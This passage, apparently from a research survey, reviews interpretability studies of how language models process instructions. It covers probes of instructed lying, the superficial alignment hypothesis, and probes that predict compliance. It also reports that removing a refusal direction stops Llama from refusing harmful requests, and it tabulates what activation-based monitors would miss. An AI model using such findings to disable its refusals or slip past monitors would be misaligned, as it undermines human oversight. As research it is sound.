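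The role the model plays seems to affect its representations more than the content of the text does. When a script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories caused much less change, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. A conversation Gemma had not produced changed the representations about as much as one it had. Lampinen and colleagues therefore prefer to call this role-play and don't conclude that the model's beliefs have changed.

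They measured the representation at the answer word, so these are effects on how the model produces its answer. Because the answer was already in place, they couldn't test directly whether the flipped representation influences what the model says. In a separate experiment they altered representations before the answer, and the same alteration could push Gemma towards opposite answers at different points in a conversation.

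### Retrieving the fact and then changing it

Campbell et al. and Yang et al. both describe lying as a two-stage process in which the model retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction. The model almost certainly retrieves the fact in some form, because its accuracy falls far below chance. It is less clear that the transformation happens in later layers than the retrieval, or that the model transforms the fact at all.

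| Study | Tokens measured or altered | Layers where the instruction matters most | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Last token for probes, last 1 to 30 for patches | 19 to 23 of 80 | Mostly production |
| Yang and colleagues | One unnamed position | From about 9 of 32, with key heads at 13 to 15 | Unclear |
| Huan and colleagues | Formatting tokens before the reply | 10 to 15 of 32 | Production |
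| Long and colleagues | Last prompt token | 10 to 16 of 32 (Llama) | Production |
| Pandey | Last prompt token | Varies by model | Production |
| Lampinen and colleagues | The answer word | From about a third of the way up | Production |

The honest and lying directions start out parallel, which is only weak evidence for a first stage of retrieval. The statements are the same under both prompts, so almost anything the model computes from their words alone will give parallel directions. To support a separate retrieval stage, the directions would have to still be parallel at layers where truth is already easy to recover. Long and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, and their better probe scored about 58% at layer 9 and 80% at layer 15, with nearly the same figures under truthful and deceptive prompts. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the directions diverge from about layer 9 in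 the same model. The two studies used different statements and perhaps different token positions. If their figures are comparable, though, the instruction starts to take effect before the fact is easy to read at the last token, and the two stages overlap.

The order that Huan and colleagues found fits a division between token positions better than one between layers. The model could work out facts about Australia at the question's tokens, as it would for an honest answer, and combine them with the instruction only at the formatting tokens. It would then retrieve the facts largely while reading the question and form the lie largely while producing the answer.

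The opposite-day results suggest that in the second stage the model adds a planned answer to the fact rather than overwriting the fact. Lampinen and colleagues found one direction that identified factual answers whether or not Gemma was supposed to give them, which would be difficult if the instruction had simply reversed the representation. That direction failed on the topics of the role-play conversations, so the fact may not stay this accessible in every context. For a plain instruction to lie, however, the evidence suggests that the model reads the statement much as usual and reverses the answer afterwards.

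## Base, instruction-tuned and larger models compared

Most of the models in these experiments had extra training to follow instructions. For several, the developers also published the base model, which learned only to predict text. Comparing the two versions shows what the extra training changed. If instructions act mainly on the reply, we would expect the extra training to have changed mainly the reply.

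This is close to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after turning a base model into a capable chatbot with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pre-training, the long first stage of predicting text, and that later training mostly teaches it the style and format to use with people. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, so researchers have tested quite different claims under the same name.

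The hypothesis also concerns whether a model learns something new or uses what it already knows, which is a separate question from whether instructions change its reading or only its replies. A model could learn to read differently using only knowledge it already had, or it could learn a new skill that it uses only while writing.

### The same judgements before and after tuning

Waldis and colleagues gave base and instruction-tuned models the same five tasks, with the instruction first. The two versions had nearly the same amount of answer information at the sample tokens on every task, though the tuned models were slightly ahead in the upper layers. The peak stayed at the same layer. At the output tokens, the tuned models had substantially more answer information, with the largest gains on oLMpics, EWOK and ToM and smaller gains on BLiMP and StereoSet. Waldis and colleagues see this as support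 for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The replies also improved most on the tasks with the largest gains at the output tokens. We would expect this if the output probe partly recovers the word the model outputs, because a base model may continue the text instead of answering the question. Part of the gain would then show only that tuned models answer the question, which we already know from their replies.

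The overlap at the sample tokens doesn't show that tuned models ignore the instruction while reading. Base models have also learned to use earlier text to interpret later text, so an instruction could help both versions equally. The two versions might also encode the answer differently, since different representations can give equal probe accuracy.

### What carries over from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with that last problem by moving probes and representations between versions of the same model. It compares base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the finished instruct versions and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies). For the experiments on knowledge and truth, the prompt gave four labelled examples and then a statement to judge as "TRUE" or "FALSE".

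To find where the models hold the relevant facts, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied representations from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The copies that moved it were at the subject, the object and the last token. In Llama, the maps of these effects for the base and instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The calculation set effects in the weaker half of the range to zero, so the correlations are weak evidence about small effects, and on two datasets the strength of the effect still differed between the versions by half the scale at some position.

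Representations copied from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those copied from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that later training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable and adds new ones. This counts against the idea that later training changes only how a model expresses what it knows. Whether the new representations also reflect a change in reading depends on where the copies failed. Failures at the subject or object of the statement would mean that the tuned model represents those words in a form the base model can't use. Failures at the last token would concern how the model produces its answer.

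In Llama, instruction tuning hardly changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones at the last token. On six datasets, a probe trained on the base model and applied to the instruct version scored within four points of a probe trained on the instruct version, and sometimes did better. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct version's representations also shifted its answers about as well as the instruct version's own direction did. At this position, however, the direction may partly encode the word "TRUE" that the model is about to write.

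Given four examples that show the task and format, a base model represents the answer just before replying much as a tuned model does. Waldis and colleagues gave their base models only a written instruction. The gains they found at output tokens may therefore mean that tuning mainly improved the models' ability to infer the task and reply format from an instruction, with little change in how they represent the answer.

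Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. They removed this direction from the model's representations to stop refusals, or added it to cause them. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
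|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct version | 1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| Base version | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect in the finished model. But adding it to the version with only supervised fine-tuning raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, so some of the mechanism was probably there before the later stages of training. Du and colleagues changed the representations at every token, so we can't tell from these results whether the direction affects how the model reads a request or only whether it refuses. They left instruction following to future work because they found it hard to define.

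### Do base models have instruction vectors they can't use?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared how base and instruction-tuned models handle instructions. Base models already form vectors that distinguish the tasks, so the researchers think tuning adds only the ability to use these vectors to select a circuit.

The evidence that tuning adds this ability is mixed. The tuned models' vectors worked best at different layers from the base model's, and combinations of more widely spread layers mattered. In the 7B models, copying the vectors into a run without an instruction helped the tuned versions more than the base version. In the 1B models, the differences between versions were less regular.

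Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe the main results of the attention-head tracing without limiting them to the tuned models, so the tracing doesn't isolate an ability that the base model lacks.

Davidson and colleagues steered several base models with instruction vectors from tuned models, which suggests the opposite. The later parts of those base models could evidently respond to a task vector, so the models may just have lacked a good enough one. The two studies took their vectors from different tokens, which might explain the disagreement. Copying a tuned model's vector into a base model at the end of the instruction, and a base model's vector into a tuned model, would test both accounts directly.

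### Changing only the output layer

A stricter test of the superficial alignment hypothesis prevents any change in reading. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, took base versions of Llama-2 and trained only the final matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next word:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Here h is the base model's vector, W is its original matrix and ΔW is the part that training can change. Training adjusted ΔW to bring the model's next-word probabilities as close as possible to those of the finished chat model. All the earlier layers stayed fixed, so the modified model represents any text exactly as the base model does.

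| Model and measure | Base | New output layer only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths problems correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, maths problems correct | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7B, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| 7B, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B, toxicity score | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

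The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, but on average only 58% of that in maths and nearly 80% of that in truthfulness. A large part of what tuning achieves therefore needs no change in how the model reads its input. Much of the improvement came from the opening of the reply. The base and chat models differed most over the first ten or so tokens, and the new layer removed nearly all of that difference. For example, starting with "To find" led the model to write a step-by-step solution.

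The rest of the improvement requires a change in earlier layers, but those layers process the reply as well as the prompt. In one example, the modified model read the question correctly but made a mistake while writing its reply. It worked out the cost of three kinds of pastry correctly, then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total of $694.

### Style, reasoning and the length of a program

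Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that more fine-tuning keeps improving performance long after the style is right. They trained Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

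where b is a constant fitted to each case. In mathematics and multi-step questions, errors of format had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning continued to fall.

They also compared a Llama-3 8B model trained on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples with one trained on 1,000 maths problems. The general model got 14.7% of a maths test right and the maths model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the general model's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the maths model's on only 0.24%. Ratings of chatbot replies, which the original support for the hypothesis relied on, can fail to reflect a large difference in ability.

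Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best, but their results don't show that the models learned to read differently. The models wrote out a chain of smaller questions and answers before the final answer, and much of the improved reasoning could have happened as they wrote those steps.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a more precise version of the hypothesis. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

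C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. This version of the hypothesis says that many tasks need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with access to it. No method can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the base version of Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on the mathematics test GSM8K, where no base model in the study scored above 29.6% unaided.

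This partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because the definition allows very high performance to need much more information than good performance. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training data included training examples for this test, which may explain some of the change.

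Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that retraining the output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" changes to that layer. But a program's length doesn't determine where it acts. A short instruction can alter the representation of every token after it, so a change can be superficial in this sense and still affect how the model reads its input.

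### Larger models

Waldis and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using the instruction-first prompt. The table shows the relative rise in answer information from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Sizes | Sample tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B to 32B | 30% | 46% |
| OLMo-2 | 1B to 32B | 20% | 30% |

Processing improved too, so the most these figures can show is that scale helps production disproportionately. Even that needs checking, because a low starting value inflates a relative gain. Suppose the smallest Qwen model's probe accuracy was s at the sample tokens and a at the output tokens. In percentage points, the gains are 0.30s and 0.46a, and the first is larger only if

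s > 1.53a

A probe on balanced yes-or-no items should score at least about 50%, so s would have to be above 76%, and the largest model's probe would then be almost perfect. For OLMo-2, by the same argument, s would have to be above 75% while the output probe scored close to chance, which is possible but unlikely. So the output tokens probably gained more in absolute terms as well.

This assumes that the percentages refer to accuracy itself, which is how Waldis and colleagues define information. If they refer to accuracy above chance, the order could reverse. With chance at 50%, a rise from 60% to 64.6% at the output tokens would be a 46% gain, and a rise from 70% to 76% at the sample tokens would be a 30% gain.

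The curves also differ in shape. At the sample tokens, Qwen models of all sizes start at a similar level and separate only as they approach their peaks. At the output tokens, the curves for models up to 3B stay flat, while those for 7B and 32B rise much higher and stay high over more layers. Waldis and colleagues suggest that production changes qualitatively above a certain model size.

Part of this could have a simpler explanation. Larger models also gave more accurate replies, which would raise the output probe's accuracy if the probe partly recovers the word the model produced. Output tokens also draw on the sample tokens, so better encoding of the sample can increase answer information in both sets of tokens.

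### Reasoning models and closed models

None of the three studies that compared representations before and after tuning tested closed frontier models or models trained at length to reason by reinforcement learning. This training has the model try many solutions and rewards the ones that reach the right answer.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. *EvoLM* (2025) cites one study in which it amplified behaviours from pre-training, another that questions whether it produces new patterns of reasoning, and a third in which it generalised better than supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a small amount of fine-tuning taught OLMo-2-1B the form of a solution, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

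Reinforcement learning could improve answers by changing how the model reads the prompt or how it writes the answer. The reward depends partly on what the model computes at the prompt, so training could teach it to encode a problem with the instruction in view. Training could also teach it to go back over the problem while writing. Comparing what the model computes at the sample tokens before and after training, with the instruction placed first and then last, would show whether training made early instructions more useful for reading.

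## What this means for trusting that a model follows instructions

Tuning can improve a model's replies without much change in how easily a probe recovers the right judgement about the input. A model may therefore compute the right judgement and still answer wrongly, so it is risky to conclude from a wrong answer that the model lacks the knowledge. Right answers are also harder to interpret, because a reply can look compliant even if the model used information the user told it to ignore. Several groups have therefore tried to predict compliance from activations instead of judging it from replies.

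### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal score can use its activations. If an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one, the difference is called hidden knowledge.

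"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's representation of a question and a candidate answer together. The best external score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the candidate was correct. They compared the scores using K, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scored higher. The probe had a higher K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

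One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three of them correctly, the "True" score five, and the probe all eight.

On 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right. On about one in six of those questions (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. By this measure, a model can contain enough information to identify an answer it didn't produce in 1,000 attempts, but it usually doesn't.

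The probe can also show only recognition, because its input includes the candidate. A high score for "Volvo Buses" therefore doesn't mean that the name was already present in the representation of the question. Waldis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models fail to express what they encode. The work fits their view, but it provides little evidence about what the model had encoded before it read the candidate.

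The probe is unlikely to have learned only which answers the model assigns high probability. Its correct training examples were the models' first choices and its wrong ones were sampled more randomly, so a probe that had learned only this would have ranked the never-sampled answers low. The probe might still rank a reference answer high because it is a real name, if many of the wrong samples were garbled.

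Orgad and colleagues had earlier used a probe to choose the best of 30 generated answers. When Gekhman and colleagues did the same with 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the reference answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. Most of the possible gain was therefore lost because the models didn't generate the answers that the probe would have chosen.

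A model can also encode information from the prompt but struggle to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models new meanings in the prompt. The models struggled to use these meanings, even when their representations encoded them. The best closed reasoning models were also unreliable on one of the two tasks, but with closed models we can't tell whether they failed to encode the patterns or failed to use them.

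When a probe outperforms a model's answers, the model doesn't necessarily have knowledge it can't express. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to the activations at one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. Early in pre-training, a probe at the last prompt token identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). But the probe also scored 37.2% on the network before any training, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. The untrained network's layers carry forward a trace of the alteration, which the probe learns to detect from labelled examples even though the network has no knowledge of the alteration.

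By the end of pre-training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model scored 89.6%. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the same finished model scored 37.7%. A low score in one setting was therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the ability in general, which supports the original caution about wrong answers.

### Does wording change the reading or the answer?

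Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. Waldis and colleagues argue that this sensitivity arises when the model produces its answer and isn't a sign that it encodes the input unstably. But their main comparison didn't include different wordings of the same instruction.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of prompts in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They used ten minimal prompts, which gave neither the task nor the allowed labels, and ten that stated both. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models on classifying film reviews by sentiment, sorting news by topic and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

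They also scored the models in two ways. One compared the probabilities of the labels, such as "positive" and "negative", as the next word. The other searched the written reply for exactly one label and counted anything else as wrong. The table gives average accuracy on film reviews for Llama-3.1-8B, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets.

| Model and prompt | Comparing label probabilities | Searching the reply |
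|---|---|---|
| Base, minimal | 69.2% (7.3) | 4.1% (3.6) |
| Base, with instruction | 85.4% (4.3) | 72.7% (21.3) |
| Tuned, minimal with examples | 95.1% (0.4) | 58.1% (22.1) |

In the last row, wording seems to matter enormously if we search the replies for a label, but hardly at all if we compare the labels' probabilities. The model nearly always gave the right label the highest probability, but the prompt affected whether it wrote that label in a recognisable form. This supports the view, which Pecher and colleagues attribute to Molfese and colleagues, that the usual ways of extracting answers underestimate models. It also means some reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored.

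Scoring doesn't explain all of the variation in accuracy. On the exam questions, the base model's accuracy with minimal prompts had a standard deviation of 14.4 points even when the researchers compared probabilities. Stating the task and the labels reduced the standard deviation to 0.6 points and raised accuracy from 43.6% to 57.0%. On news topics, however, instructions lowered accuracy with the same scoring.

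Comparing the probabilities of labels can also mislead. With minimal prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the comparison was between words the model was very unlikely to write. Pecher and colleagues warn that such comparisons may be close to random and may overestimate what a model can do.

Pecher and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to see where a prompt's wording takes effect. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the right label almost as well with minimal prompts as with instructions. Probe accuracy usually peaked around layer 20 and then fell to about chance in the last layers. They conclude that vague prompts mainly affect the final layers and the output.

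The first part of this result supports Waldis and colleagues, but the fall in probe accuracy in the last layers is unlikely to be a loss of information. The model's choice between two labels is a linear boundary in the final vector at the last prompt token, so if that choice is 85% accurate, a linear probe on that vector could be too. If a probe scores at chance, either it failed to find this boundary or the researchers applied it to a different vector.

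Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, found a direction in the model's representations that predicts whether it will follow an instruction. The direction was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task, and they attribute sensitivity to phrasing to the way the model encodes the prompt. This could still be compatible with the seemingly opposite view of Waldis and colleagues, because an effect on the encoding of the prompt's last token would count as production. A better test would reword an instruction in front of a fixed text and look for changes at the text's own tokens.

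### Instructions to ignore information

People often tell a model to disregard something it can see or already knows. A teacher might include a student's guess and ask the model not to be swayed by it. An employer might tell it to ignore an applicant's sex, and a forecaster might ask it to predict an election as if it knew nothing about events after 2020. In each case, a sensible answer is weak evidence that the model complied.

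We should expect the information in a hint to remain decodable, because a later instruction can't change the hint's vectors and later tokens take in at least a trace of it. That trace can apparently survive even if the model hasn't learned to use it. In the untrained networks that Rubin and colleagues studied, a probe could still identify the altered sentence 256 tokens later with 21.5% accuracy, compared with 10.9% when they altered nothing.

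Two experiments described earlier come close to testing an instruction to ignore something. Lindsey told a model not to think about a word, and Waldis and colleagues asked a letter-counting question. Neither tested whether a hint still changes a model's decision after the model is told to disregard it. They support the claim that information persists, but not the stronger claim that it keeps affecting decisions.

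A test of that would change the forbidden information and keep everything else the same. For a hint in a multiple-choice question,

influence = P(model chooses C when the hint is C) − P(model chooses C when the hint is B)

Researchers would measure this with and without the instruction to ignore the hint. These figures are invented:

| Instruction | Hint is C | Hint is B | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
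| None about the hint | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Ignore the hint | 62% | 48% | 14 points |

Here the instruction works fairly well but not completely. A single reply isn't enough to show this, because a model that answers C after the hint C might have chosen it anyway. The model's explanation may not help either. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that a prompt's structure could bias a model towards a wrong answer to a factual question it could otherwise answer correctly, and that the model could then give a plausible justification for the wrong answer.

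A model told to ignore a demographic attribute can show no preference on average and still let the attribute change many decisions. For example, it might favour women for some jobs and men for others, so that the two preferences cancel out. Researchers therefore need to compare individual pairs of applications that differ only in the attribute. They also need to send identical applications twice to find out how often the decision changes by chance.

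Knowledge of later events is harder to test because it is in the model's weights, where no edit to the prompt can remove it. A correct forecast of a past election could come from good reasoning or from memory. Researchers could compare the model with another whose training data ended before the election, or check whether its forecasts get much worse for events after its own training data ends. Both comparisons are rough, because two models differ in other ways and some periods are harder to predict than others.

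Deleting forbidden information from the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it, because the model can't use what it never receives. Deletion works less well for an applicant's sex, which a name, a hobby or a former school may still reveal.

### Predicting compliance from activations

A probe that could predict when a model would break an instruction would be useful even if nobody knew why the model broke it. Heo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a reply would follow an instruction, using requirements that a program can check. The probes had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance) on tasks that weren't in the training data, but were near chance on new types of instruction.

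A probe trained on requests to include a keyword in an email might also work when the request is for a poem, but probably wouldn't work for a request to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Pushing the model's representations along the predictive direction made it follow instructions slightly more often, so the direction seems to have some connection to the behaviour. But the probes don't measure instruction-following in general.

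Even a successful probe may rely on something simple, such as prompt length, since long prompts tend to contain harder requests. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which also predicts success before the model replies, includes a comparison probe whose only input is the prompt's word count. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), Heo and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates based on models' internal states were somewhat better than those from existing methods, but still inadequate in more complex cases. Existing methods performed worst on subtle errors.

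In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested directly for a general signal of compliance. They used nine tasks, including writing a given number of words, avoiding a word, producing JSON and writing in a formal style. For Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained one probe for each task and a general probe on all nine.

| Model | Average of the nine task-specific probes | General probe |
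|---|---|---|
| Llama | 76% | 72% |
| Gemma | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen | 71% | 63% |

These accuracies are averages over all layers and token positions, including positions where every probe did badly. The gap of four to eight points is modest, but other results are also evidence against a single signal. Probes for one task worked on some related tasks and failed on others. When the researchers removed the information that the general probe used, most task-specific probes worked almost as well as before. In Qwen, text processed without any instruction often activated the probes' directions more strongly than replies to real requests did, so those probes were probably detecting general features of text.

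The wrong replies make the task-specific results more convincing because they were correct replies to other requests. For example, a good 20-word sentence became a wrong answer when paired with a request for five words. In the sentiment task, the same review can be right for one request and wrong for another, so a probe can succeed there only if the model's representation reflects how well the reply matches the request. The JSON task gives weaker evidence of this, because a probe could recognise invalid JSON without any information about the request.

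The same design also undermines Rocchetti and Ferrara's conclusion that models monitor constraints as they write and do little planning beforehand. They infer this because probe accuracy stayed near 50% at the tokens just before the reply and rose sharply once the reply began. But the researchers had collected the replies in advance and fed them in after the prompts. Because of the causal mask, the vectors before a reply are the same whether a right or a wrong reply follows. If each prompt has as many right replies as wrong ones, no probe at those tokens can beat 50%, however much the model plans.

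Heo and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.88 for predicting a model's own success. Rocchetti and Ferrara's result doesn't conflict with this, because they tested whether a model registers that a supplied text fits a request. A monitor based on their probes would check text that has already been written. It could be useful for tone or topic, but Rocchetti and Ferrara checked five of their nine tasks with short pieces of code, which would need less computation and be more reliable than a probe.

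### When the system prompt and the user disagree

A developer may tell a model in the system prompt to answer only in JSON, and a user may then ask it for plain prose. Developers generally want the system prompt to take precedence. For *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements and tested eight models, trying each requirement both as the system's and as the user's. Without a conflict, every model met the requirements at least 94% of the time. When the requirements conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in the model that followed it most often.

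They then trained probes on Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which side would win. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so a probe that always predicted "user" would score 0.50.

| What the classifier used | Peak balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations, difference between the two class averages | 0.81 |
| Activations, logistic regression | 0.92 |
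| Activations, class averages corrected for spread | 0.97 |
| Only the pair of requirements, their order and the style of each prompt | 0.80 |
| Activations, with shuffled labels | About 0.50 |

The important comparison is with the classifier in the fourth row, which never saw the model's activations. It was right 80% of the time because some requirements win much more often than others. The simplest activation probe was only one point better. The best was 17 points better, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues take as evidence that the activations carry information beyond the features of the input. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes beat the same kind of classifier by 20 and 16 points.

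However, the baseline may be too weak, because it only adds a weight for each pair of requirements to a single weight for their order. Suppose a model always answers in prose when the choice is between prose and JSON. It follows the system instruction when that instruction specifies prose, but not when it specifies JSON. The effect of order may be reversed for other pairs, so a single weight can't capture it. A classifier with a separate weight for each pair in each order would predict this model perfectly. Until researchers run that comparison, part of the 17 points could reflect a preference for certain formats rather than a decision about whose instruction to follow.

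The three activation probes also pointed in very different directions, and the most accurate one was not the most useful for changing the reply. On four of the conflicts, Llama followed the system in 13.2% of coherent replies. Adding a direction averaged from four probes, one for each conflict, raised this to 53.0%. Adding the direction with the best separation raised it to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Even the averaged direction failed in two of the eight arrangements. In the JSON conflict, it had almost no effect when the system asked for one format, but compliance reached 85% when the system asked for the other.

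### What a monitor could and couldn't catch

| Monitor based on | Could catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | A wrong answer when the model also produced a better one | Cases in which the model never produces the right answer |
| Heo and colleagues | Likely failures before the reply starts, for familiar types of instruction | New types of instruction |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | A written reply that breaks a familiar kind of requirement | Failures before any text appears, and new kinds of requirement |
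| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | A reply about to favour the user in a familiar conflict of format or style | Conflicts over meaning or safety, which they didn't test |

None of these monitors would detect a model that follows the requested format but uses forbidden information, because the researchers labelled replies by whether they visibly met the requirements, not by how the model produced them. Unfamiliar prompts also caused problems in the lying experiments, where the classifier based on paths through the layers lost 13 points on them.

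Even an accurate monitor can also raise many false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 97% of failures and 97% of successes. If a model follows the system in 96% of conflicts, then out of 1,000 conflicts, the monitor flags about 39 of the 40 failures and about 29 of the 960 successes, so more than two in five alarms are false. In Llama, which follows the system only 10% of the time, nearly every alarm would be right, but a monitor adds little when we already expect the model to fail. These estimates assume that the monitor would be just as accurate on conflicts outside the training data, which may be optimistic.

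### Choosing a repair

Waldis and colleagues recommend addressing processing failures with training and production failures with changes at generation time, such as calibration (correcting a model's general preference for certain labels), steering, more context, and letting the model reason for longer.

Before choosing a repair, it's worth checking whether the model only got the format wrong. In the experiments by Pecher and colleagues, stating the task and the labels raised the base Llama-3.1-8B's score on film reviews from 4.1% to 72.7% when they searched its replies for an answer. Adding two worked examples per label was the most consistent repair overall. Calibration helped a little less, and combining it with examples added little, probably because both correct the same problem.

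Steering has worked less consistently. Heo and colleagues got only a slight improvement from it, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues got a much larger one, but on only four conflicts in one model. Yang and colleagues corrected some failed replies by strengthening the shared task heads, which suggests that steering helps most when the model represents the task too weakly. Choosing among many samples can't recover an answer that the model never writes.

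There is less evidence on whether training can repair how a model processes its input. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After these models were trained to follow instructions, a probe on the image tokens could identify which object the instruction referred to. The instruction therefore affected how the models represented their input, which is the kind of change Waldis and colleagues have in mind. But it isn't yet clear that this change made the robots more successful, since the link between the probe's accuracy and successful execution wasn't statistically significant with only 15 scenes. The result also may not carry over to models that read only text.

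Retraining may not be the only way to improve how a model processes its input. Repeating the prompt, as Leviathan and colleagues did, is easy to try first. An improvement wouldn't prove that the original failure was in processing, though, because the model can also draw on the second copy when it writes its reply.
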